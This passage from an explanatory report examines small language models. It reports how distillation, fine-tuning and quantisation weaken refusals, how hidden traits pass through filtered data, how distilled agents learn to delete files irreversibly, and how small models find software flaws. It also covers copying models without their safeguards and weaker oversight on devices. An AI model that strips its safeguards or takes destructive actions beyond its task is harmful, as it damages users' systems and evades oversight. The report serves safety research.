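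| Student and test | Before | Ordinary | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

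Distillation in chat format made every student more compliant with harmful requests, even though the training material contained nothing harmful. But ordinary fine-tuning did slightly more damage in half of the comparisons, and distillation was clearly worse only on HarmBench, for Llama and Gemma. The main hazard for developers may therefore be any further training of a finished chat model, with or without a teacher.

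Plain text was safer in every row, but it improved instruction following less. Budathoki and colleagues say that the student's template is the main cause of the safety loss, but their figures suggest that the cause is the combination of the student's and teacher's templates. When only the student used the chat template, Llama's HarmBench rate was 13.4% and Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 18.3%, both close to their starting values. The large losses appeared when both student and teacher used it. The benefit of plain text also shrank when the test prompts lacked chat markers. Without them, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 19.9% for the original model.

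All of this training used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the model's original weights and learns a small correction to each large table of them:

new weights = W + (α/r) × B × A

W is the frozen table, B and A are two thin tables that the software trains, α sets the strength of the correction, and r, the rank, is the width of the thin tables. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, full training adjusts about 16.8 million values, while LoRA at rank 8, the setting used here, adjusts 65,536. The researchers expect full training to produce the same kind of damage, but they didn't test it.

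### A safe teacher with less safe students

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to make student models safer. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three chat models on its replies. They then measured how often each model gave an unsafe answer on a separate set of 3,150 prompts, also in ten languages. The teacher, o1-mini, gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these, a lower rate than any of the students had before this training.

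| Student | Before | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Copying the safer teacher made all three students less safe, although Llama's change could have been due to chance. Gemma's failure rate more than quadrupled. Training all of Gemma's parameters instead of using LoRA, a lighter method, gave almost the same failure rate, 19.8%, so LoRA didn't cause the decline in this case. Larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

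The last column comes from a follow-up experiment. Many of o1-mini's replies went beyond a simple refusal, for example by discussing sensitive history or handling a risky role-play without giving away anything dangerous. An automatic grader classified 33.1% of the replies as borderline cases like these and 57.2% as simple refusals. Training only on the simple refusals cut Llama's failure rate to less than half its original level and Qwen's by about 30%. Gemma's failure rate still rose, but by 7 points instead of nearly 17.

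Distillation measurably passed on safety here, as it did in the EASE experiments in the previous section, where small models learned from a larger model's written reasoning to resist disguised requests. In both cases the researchers chose the examples to teach safety. Here, dropping the borderline replies also removed roughly two-fifths of the data, which could have changed the outcome by itself. A student trained only on short refusals might also score better by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and counting unsafe answers wouldn't reveal this.

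### Which explanations have evidence behind them?

The simplest explanation is that the distillation data contain no refusals to imitate. This easily accounts for a student model that starts from a base model and never learned to refuse. But Budathoki and colleagues used students that had learned to refuse before distillation, so it can't fully explain their results. Adding safety examples helps, but that is weak evidence for this explanation because it would probably help whatever the cause.

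For students that already refuse, overwriting is a more likely explanation. Refusal depends on the same parameters that later training adjusts, and training on harmless tasks does nothing to preserve it. Researchers call the general phenomenon catastrophic forgetting. The damage from ordinary fine-tuning fits this explanation, and so do some measurements inside the models. Budathoki and colleagues took the average internal activity for harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones, which gives a "refusal direction". They then compared this direction before and after distillation, on a scale where 1 means unchanged. It scored 0.53 to 0.75 after distillation on chat-format text and 0.97 to 0.99 after distillation on plain text. But the Llama student trained on plain text scored 0.97 and its HarmBench rate still rose from 12.2% to 29.8%, which a shift in this direction can't explain.

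Zhang, Liu and colleagues report another sign of forgetting: their student models scored 4.6 to 7.8 points lower on school mathematics after distillation. The follow-up experiment weakens this argument. Llama's mathematics score fell slightly more when it was trained on simple refusals (from 70.4% to 61.5%), yet it became much safer, so a model can lose mathematical ability without losing its refusals.

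Zhang, Liu and colleagues also suggest that students magnify a teacher's small flaws, which would make o1-mini's 3.1% failure rate grow in its students. Earlier research found something similar with gender bias, but nobody has tested it here. A direct test would remove the teacher's unsafe replies from the data and retrain the students. The team removed data to test only one cause, the borderline replies. Their result suggests that a small student learns the engaged, informative tone of a careful answer more easily than the judgement about where to stop.

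### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Those explanations all concern the visible content of the training examples. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues described how a trait can pass through examples that seem unrelated to it. They gave a teacher model a hidden instruction, such as to love owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except properly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. This student named the owl more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Harmful tendencies could also be passed on this way, and the effect occurred mainly when teacher and student began as the same model.

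The researchers also proved a theorem that shows why the shared start matters. Suppose that teacher and student both begin with parameters θ, and that a small training step gives the teacher its trait by changing them by d. For an input x, the teacher's output changes by about J(x)d, where J(x) records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The student then takes one small step, of size η, to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's:

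student's change ≈ η × average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)d

d · (student's change) ≈ η × average of |J(x)d|² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so to a first approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher's step increased its preference for owls, the student's step either increases the student's preference too or leaves it unchanged.

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, illustrates this. Its answers to number exercises depend on a + b, while its liking for owls depends on b alone. The teacher's b rises by 0.4, so its exercise answers also rise by 0.4. A student with η = 0.5 trained on those answers raises both parameters by 0.2, because both affect the answers equally. It thus gains half of the teacher's added liking for owls from exercises that never mention them. A student with a different internal layout could match the exercises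 by changing parameters unrelated to owls. However, the theorem covers only one small step towards the teacher's exact outputs, whereas the experiments take thousands of steps on filtered text.

Later experiments confirm the effect but suggest it is fragile. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, tested it in models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump, one student based on Qwen2.5 7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control. A simple classifier could barely tell the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. But some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's preferred animal. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral 8B.

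Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on how the student trains. Before training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterward, it mentioned them in 50.4% at LoRA rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on Qwen's system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Training with the default prompt and testing without it lowered the rank-32 figure to 12.9%. The theorem doesn't depend on LoRA, so it evidently leaves out much of what determines whether a trait transfers.

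*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student learns a steering vector from its teacher. A steering vector is a fixed pattern that can change a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 30 students moved an average of 26% of the way along the internal direction that their teachers' instructions produced.

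The risk in ordinary distillation is limited because the teacher and student must start from the same model. R1 and its Qwen and Llama students came from different models, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Pruned models are a more plausible case because they begin with some of their teacher's parameters, but these experiments didn't include any. The risk is also greater when a developer distils from someone else's version of the open-weight model that their student is built on. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher with deliberately weakened safety can pass the weakness on through harmless data, and recommends attacking the finished student to check for it.

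### Agents that learn to delete

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) looked for a similar effect in agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 150 tasks in which deleting a file or account was correct, which gave it a strong habit of deleting things. This teacher then wrote 400 plans for 60 harmless jobs, such as listing a directory. The researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it, and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

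The student was given 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that had broken the rules, where it could either delete something or choose a reversible action. It chose the destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of that came from a general habit of acting at once, which students of harmless teachers also picked up. In a more realistic test, where the agent could investigate before acting and its commands took effect, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for a control student whose teacher had learned from the same tasks with reversible actions.

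Individual runs varied widely around the average. Three runs of the first test that differed only in their random seeds gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Some transfer also occurred to a different model family. A Qwen student went from 16.2% before training to 25.5% after, but one of its three runs fell well below the starting level. The students mostly obeyed when a task explicitly forbade deletion.

Dang and colleagues couldn't identify how the habit passed to the students. They had another model check the filtered plans for hints of destruction, but it removed only one of 1,200, and students trained on the rest were no safer. The original filter had removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so the selection of remaining tasks might contain information that no single plan does. The habit may not have spread in the same way as the animal preferences.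 Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, and plans for handling files are much closer to the behaviour being tested than lists of numbers are.

Caution also passed from teacher to student. On tasks where deletion was the right action, a student whose teacher preferred reversible actions chose a reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original model. This may be ordinary imitation, since the filter hadn't removed reversible actions from the student's training plans.

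### What quantisation adds

Before a small model reaches a phone, its developer often also quantises it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) tested 66 quantised variants of four models on four safety tests. Both main approaches, rounding a finished model and training with the rounding in place, could weaken safety. Some of the training-based methods did worse, and no method was best for every model, test and number of bits.

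Several quantisation methods need extra training data, so they can weaken refusals as any fine-tuning can. *Q-resafe* (2025) tested Llama 2 7B Chat, which complied with 0.3% of harmful requests at full precision. After quantisation with AQLM, it complied with 18.5% when the extra data were ordinary conversations, and with more than 75% when the data were made from harmful requests. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* finds that later fine-tuning also erodes a quantised model's safety training more easily than a full-precision model's.

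Routine quality checks can miss the damage. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, compressing each model's temporary memory of the conversation but leaving its weights unchanged. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. The number of bits at which refusals began to collapse differed between model families, so a setting that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

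## Can a small model have the dangerous capabilities that frontier frameworks test for?

Small models trail the frontier by many months in general capability. They probably trail by more on tasks that need rare knowledge or a long chain of correct steps, such as making a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack. But a much smaller model can often do what only the largest models could do a year earlier. Some models that fit on a single graphics card can already spot a flaw in a selected piece of code, which is one part of a cyberattack, about as well as much larger models can.

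### The case for watching the frontier

Frontier safety frameworks focus on a few severe dangers, chiefly help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks, and models that act on their own beyond anyone's control. All of these take a lot of skill. Kembery describes the link between compute and performance as one of the best-supported findings in machine learning, so the first model with any of these capabilities will probably come from a developer with a very large budget.

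*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous capability more in larger models. Many small models have weak refusals, but this matters less if they can provide little dangerous information.

Recent jumps in hacking ability also came from frontier models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had produced 181 working exploits (attacks that use a software flaw) for the Firefox browser in a test where the earlier Opus 4.6 had produced two. Opus 4.6 was also a frontier model and only about two months old, so a small lead in general capability can evidently make a large difference in a dangerous capability like hacking.

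Attacks with many steps are especially hard for weaker models. If a model completes each step with probability p and cannot retry, it completes 32 steps in a row with probability p³², which is 72% for p = 0.99, 19% for p = 0.95 and less than 0.1% for p = 0.8. Real agents can retry, so these figures are too pessimistic, but small differences in reliability per step still become large differences over a long attack.

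The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated attack of this length on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, far more than any small model. The simulation had no active defenders, which makes it easier than an attack on a well-protected company.

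### How long does the lead last?

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that models running on a single high-end gaming card, which cost under $2,500, matched the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. Such a card can run models of up to about 33 billion parameters, some of which are too big to count as small here. But Epoch's data also include smaller ones. The table shows how long three of them came after the first frontier model with at least the same score:

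| Model | Parameters | Lag on hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Lag on broad knowledge and reasoning (MMLU Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 15 billion | 4.8 months | 6.3 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, distilled into Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 8.5 months | 12.5 months |
| Hunyuan 4B | 4 billion | 10.7 months | 17.2 months |

The lag was longer on MMLU Pro for all three, and longest for the smallest model. This fits the earlier evidence that small models catch up faster in reasoning than in knowledge. Epoch also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

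Scores from 2026 suggest that small models are still following the frontier closely. In April, Artificial Analysis reported that some models, including the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, could match the scores of frontier reasoning models from less than a year earlier, even without writing out their reasoning first. By November there were stronger ones. These scores are on the company's Progress Index, which combines many tests into one scale of general capability:

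| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Undisclosed | 368 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 323 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 306 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 303 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 7 billion | 263 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 254 |

The scores of the four smallest models come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. The other two come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which dates the frontier's progress on the same index. A proprietary model had reached Ergo's score 177 days before 3 December, so the frontier must have passed 306 by then. The best model under 40 billion parameters is therefore at least six months behind. K2 Horizon 7B is further behind, though it outscores a Google model more than four times its size.

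Much larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Raschka put the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind, and Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. The lag seems to be longer in hacking. AISI measured 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months as of October. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Small models presumably lag even further behind in hacking.

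### Why the compute requirement falls

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall from C₁ to C₂ is

years = ln(C₁/C₂) / ln r

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 53 times as much compute as training the 8-billion-parameter version. At the sixfold rate, a developer could match the large model's general capability with the small model's training compute after ln 53 / ln 6, or about 2.2 years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites rates from 3 to 60 times a year, which would change the wait to between 3.6 years and just under one year.

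These rates describe general capability, and a dangerous skill could spread faster or slower. Kembery also cautions that progress in shrinking models may run into unknown limits. One limit is already visible in Li's tests, where newer models were hardly better at recalling obscure facts than older ones of the same size. If help with a biological weapon depends on such facts, small models may become able to provide it later than their scores in mathematics or science would suggest. A search tool could supply published facts, but much practical laboratory skill is hard to learn from text.

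### Who gains when a capability spreads?

Pilz, Heim and Brown, whose work Kembery draws on, distinguish two effects of efficiency gains. The access effect lets more people, including malicious ones, obtain a given capability. The performance effect lets the developers with the most compute get better performance from it.

If one developer can use 10²⁶ FLOP for training, another can use 10²³, and efficiency improves sixfold a year for both, the smaller developer reaches the larger one's present capability after ln 1,000 / ln 6, or about 3.9 years. By then, the larger developer can achieve with 10²⁶ FLOP what would take 10²⁹ today. So when a dangerous capability becomes common, the leading developers will have known about it for years, and defenders may have much better models than attackers.

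Anthropic tried to use this head start by first giving Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair important software. Anthropic expects language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but says attackers could gain the advantage during the transition. AISI similarly describes the lag of open-weight models as time to prepare.

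Better models help defenders only if defenders have access to them and enough time to act on what they find. Publishing the details of a fix before users receive it can also create a risk. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, before the updates had reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 each. In biology, defenders may have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, which takes far longer than a software update.

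People who work on open models disagree about how much these delays matter. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both points could be true, since Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most hospitals.

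A dangerous capability can also spread without a small model. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. He considers the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. A small model with the same capability would run on a gaming card or a phone instead of a few expensive chips, so many more people could use it and its use would be even harder to monitor.

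### Copying a model without permission

Distillation can shorten the lag, and it doesn't require the teacher's weights, because a student model can be trained on answers from the teacher's public service. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "adversarial distillation" when someone does it covertly to copy a model's abilities, often against the developer's terms of use. The most valuable answers contain the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, so companies usually hide most of it from users.

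How much the student learns depends on how many answers the copier can collect and how much compute is available for training. In one day, 4,000 accounts sending 100 prompts each could collect 400,000 answers, as many as Thinking Machines used in its distillation experiment. The Frontier Model Forum considers such copying hard to detect because each prompt can look like an ordinary customer's.

The Forum's main safety concern is that a model's capabilities can be copied without its safeguards. For example, a student model could learn advanced coding but little or none of its teacher's safety training, and someone could then use it in cyberattacks. This is plausible, because even authorised distillation often weakens a student's refusals. But the Forum doesn't report testing any copied model or say how often such copying happens. Its members are the companies whose models are copied, so they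 also have commercial reasons to want the copying stopped.

The dangerous part of a teacher's knowledge may be the hardest to copy. If the teacher refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, the copier gets no text on that subject for training a student. The student can still learn general skills in science, programming or the use of tools, but its user would have to apply them to a harmful purpose. A small student can also store less detailed knowledge than its teacher, however many answers it trains on. Adversarial distillation is therefore a more direct way to get a capable coding model than a model that can advise on weapons. The copier can also add safety training afterwards, so a copied model isn't necessarily unsafe.

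### Small models that find software flaws

A model can be weak overall and still be good at one dangerous task. The best evidence comes from a dispute over Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced found serious flaws in widely used software, including a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Stanislav Fort is the chief scientist of AISLE, which builds AI security tools and so competes with Anthropic in this area. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), he tested whether much cheaper models could find the same flaws.

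He gave eight models the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, with some background on where its data came from. All eight found it, including the smallest, gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token. Results varied more on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss explained it fully and Kimi K2 came close, but gpt-oss-20b missed it and Qwen3 32B described the code as robust. The third test used harmless code that looked vulnerable. gpt-oss-20b answered correctly, while the larger gpt-oss and several frontier models did not.

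Fort, however, had pointed the models at the right code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that finding one bad function among thousands is a large part of the work. The security company Semgrep tested this in *Needles and haystacks* (2026) with five models, none of them small: three frontier models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each model had eight attempts at each flaw with the whole file in view, and none of the 80 attempts gave a fully correct answer. The models did much better when they saw only the relevant function.

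Semgrep's result supports the objection, but the frontier models in the test (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) failed too, so it isn't evidence that small models are particularly bad at searching. Semgrep also used a simple prompt, whereas a company that specialises in this work can divide the search into parts and tell the model what to look for.

Fort then built such a system. In Fort, in *System Over Model* (2026), a cheap model first writes a short briefing on each file, then looks for flaws, and finally reviews its own findings several times. This is how three open-weight models did in his two studies, with three attempts at each task:

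| Model | Found the flaw in the function | Cleared the repaired function | Found the flaw in the whole file | Cleared the repaired file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When gpt-oss-20b saw only the function, it reported a flaw every time, even after the repair, so its perfect score on the function is weak evidence that it understood the code. With the full system, it found the flaw in a 1,653-line file in two of three attempts and stopped reporting it after the repair. "Cleared" in the last column means only that the system didn't report this flaw, and it may have raised other false alarms. Fort also knew what the flaw was when he ran the test.

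His scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel is better evidence, because nobody knew in advance what it would find. The system ran OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, GPT-5.4 nano, on about 35,000 files and reported hundreds of possible flaws. Fort and his colleagues examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones, with help from coding assistants, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one. The FreeBSD security team was still investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old, when Fort published. The scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the tests cost less than $100 in total.

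That review was essential because even a low error rate produces many false alarms in a search this large. Suppose 20 of 35,000 files contain a serious flaw, and a scanner catches two-thirds of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the sound files. It would report about 13 real flaws and 350 false ones, so fewer than 4% of its reports would be right. Fort didn't publish an overall false-alarm rate. His system reliably found only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier discovered in the encryption library OpenSSL, and he expects it to miss many of the more complex ones. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, he distinguished these "toy experiments with tiny models" from AISLE's real work, so the company's wider record isn't evidence about small models.

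Finding a flaw is also only the first step in an attack. Fort asked the open models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and most gave sensible analyses. None found the method Mythos had used to get around the main technical obstacle. Several proposed alternatives, but nobody tested them. Defenders can repair the flaw without solving that problem, so at this level of ability cheap models may help them more than attackers, if they have time to sort through the false alarms.

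Fort's results don't extend to the smallest models. The models whose sizes he gave all had at least 20 billion parameters, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of GPT-5.4 nano. His results show that a model with part of a dangerous skill can run on a gaming graphics card, but not that such a model can run on a phone.

### Specialised models in biology

Some biological models are also narrow and comparatively small. They train on protein or genome sequences instead of general text, so all their parameters can be used for one subject. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has about 93 million parameters, fewer than any of the language models in Li's test of obscure facts. Its purpose is benign, but it shows that a model's size is a poor guide to its ability in a specialised field. The US government recognised this in its 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked.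 The order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold.

A specialised model of this kind usually can't plan an experiment or explain a laboratory technique, so it is probably more useful to a trained biologist than to a novice. A language model might fill some of these gaps by using the specialised model as a tool. A safety test of either model alone could then miss what the two can do together.

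## What changes when a small model is built into millions of products?

When a company puts the same small model on millions of phones, a mistake that would be a nuisance in one conversation can add up to serious harm. All the copies can make the same mistake at once, and the company has more trouble noticing and correcting mistakes on devices it doesn't control. But a small model is the better choice for some jobs, because on the user's own device it can check private messages without sending them anywhere and can work without an internet connection.

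### Where small models run

Apple's 2026 range includes two language models for its own devices. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced, for the company's most capable hardware, has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The full model stays in flash storage, and the software copies the parts needed for each request into working memory. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes both models as distilled from Google's Gemini models. Apple says only that it built them "in collaboration with Google", and The Next Web's *Apple’s real AI story isn’t Siri* notes that press reports contradicted one another on this point.

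The equivalent on Android phones is Gemini Nano, which *Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026) says was available on more than 140 million devices by April 2026. Google based the next version, Gemini Nano 4, on Gemma 4. *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (Android Authority, 2026) reported that only seven phones supported it at the end of August, so most devices with Gemini Nano must still have had an older version. The number of phones that can run generative AI is growing quickly. *Маленькие ИИ-модели постепенно покоряют мир* (Antipov, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that they made up just over a third of smartphones shipped in 2025 and that the share would reach 45% by the end of 2026.

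Gemini Nano also runs in desktop versions of Google's Chrome browser, where it has helped identify scam websites since 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). Many people have it without knowing. In May 2026 the computer scientist Alexander Hanff reported that Chrome downloads the model, a file of about 4 GB, without asking. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* describes its reporter then finding the file on a Mac. Google replied that the model has been available since 2024, removes itself when the device runs short of resources, and has had an off switch since February 2026, according to TechBriefly (2026).

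Other companies' apps use these models too. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* says developers' apps can call the same on-device model that powers Apple's own features. The apps share one copy, so users don't have to download a model for each app, according to MacStories' *Foundation Models, Apps, and Shortcuts*. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* predicts that a model Apple or Android favours will be widely used on phones, because limited memory makes it impractical for many developers to include a model in their own apps.

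Companies also use cheaper models in free chat services and for routine jobs in teams of agents, where a larger model plans the work and divides it up. The companies rarely publish these models' sizes or how many requests each one handles. Some may be too large to count as small in this report.

### Adding up the harm

A rough estimate of the harm from a model's mistakes multiplies four numbers:

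expected harm = uses × error rate × chance that someone acts on the error × average cost

In this invented example, a phone feature is a hundred times less likely to make a mistake than a specialist tool, but does more harm:

| Invented example | Phone feature | Specialist tool |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per day | 500 million | 2,000 |
| Error rate | 0.1% | 10% |
| Errors per day | 500,000 | 200 |
| Chance that someone acts on an error | 1% | 30% |
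| Errors acted on per day | 5,000 | 60 |
| Average cost of each | $20 | $500 |
| Expected harm per day | $100,000 | $30,000 |

The phone feature's developer would have to cut the error rate from 0.1% to 0.03% to reduce the harm to the specialist tool's level. The developer could get the same reduction by making people less likely to act on errors, for example by showing the original text next to a summary.

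Nobody outside the companies knows these numbers for a real product. Google's 140 million is the number of devices on which Gemini Nano is available, and many of their owners may never use it. If each device handled ten requests a day with an error rate of 0.1%, the model would make 1.4 million mistakes a day, but the request count and the error rate are both guesses. Small models do badly on tests of factual recall, but those tests don't measure the error rate here, because most phone features work on text that the user already has. Apple's published results for AFM 3 Core only compare it with its predecessor. Human graders preferred the new model's answer on 45.6% of prompts and the old model's on 23.3%, which is an improvement, but the results don't measure how often the new model is wrong.

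The calculation should also include a comparison with what would happen without the model. A scam warning system that misses many scams could still reduce harm if people would otherwise have had no warning. The average harm per error is also misleading when most errors are harmless and a few are disastrous, as might be the case for advice about medicines.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

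An expected-harm calculation gives the same result whether errors are spread out or happen all at once. Suppose a million phones each summarise the same news alert, and the model gets one alert in 1,000 wrong. If the phones made mistakes independently, each alert would be summarised falsely on about 1,000 phones. If they all behaved identically, 999 alerts in 1,000 would cause no errors, and the remaining one would produce a million false summaries. The average is 1,000 errors per alert in both cases.

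The spread around that average is very different. For N copies with error rate p, where ρ is the correlation between any two copies' errors,

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

The standard deviation is about 32 errors when the correlation ρ is 0 and about 31,600 when ρ is 1. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 3,160.

An error can do more harm per person when more people see it. If a million people read the same false report about a bank, they might all try to withdraw their money, whereas 1,000 people reading it would hardly matter. Someone who doubts the report may ask a friend, whose phone shows the same thing. Sharing an error also has some benefit, because more people notice it and one correction fixes it everywhere.

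Identical copies of a model don't always give identical answers. Phones differ in language, software version and the other text in the prompt, and many products add some randomness to word choice. These differences make errors less correlated across copies, but a mistake that comes from something the model never learned is still likely to appear on most phones.

Switching to a different model doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Had they picked at random among the three wrong options in a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies.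 Shared errors are therefore not limited to small models. Nearly all the models that Dasu and colleagues tested also accepted the same invented JavaScript package.

Deliberate attacks seem to carry over less well between different models. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the disguise that worked best on one small model was usually not the best against another, even one trained on the same data. But an attack that works on one copy of a model also works on identical copies. A scammer with an ordinary phone could rewrite a message until the phone's detector stopped flagging it, without the company seeing any of the attempts, and then send it to everyone whose phone has the same detector.

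### What the company can no longer do

When a model runs in a data centre, its provider can record requests, look for patterns of misuse and have a second model check the answers. It can also replace a faulty model for everyone in an hour or so. Running the model on the user's device removes or weakens all of these controls.

Google's scam detection for text messages shows how monitoring can miss errors when it relies on user reports. In 2025 Google told the technology news site The Stack that it would use only messages flagged by users to improve the system. This protects privacy, but it gives Google a sample of errors that underrepresents missed scams. Users will notice at once if they get a false warning about a message from their sister, but those who get no warning about a real scam may have nothing to report until their money is gone, and may never connect the loss with the detector.

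Outside filters are harder to enforce, but a company can put filters on the device. Apple says it uses separate guardrail models for particular languages. Most users can't remove such a filter from a locked phone, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one.

Withdrawing a model takes longer because each device has to receive the change. Android handles Gemini Nano through a system app called AICore, which keeps both old and new data for up to three days after an update to keep the phone working reliably, according to Jetstream's *What Is Android AICore (Gemini Nano)?* Three days is quick, but a phone that is switched off or offline can't get an update at all, and nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have copied it.

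These losses matter less when the model is used only for a narrow task. A feature that shortens a message gives the model the text and a fixed instruction, so the user has little chance to ask for anything dangerous. The model also doesn't have to recall obscure facts, though it can still misread the text.

### Apple's false news alerts

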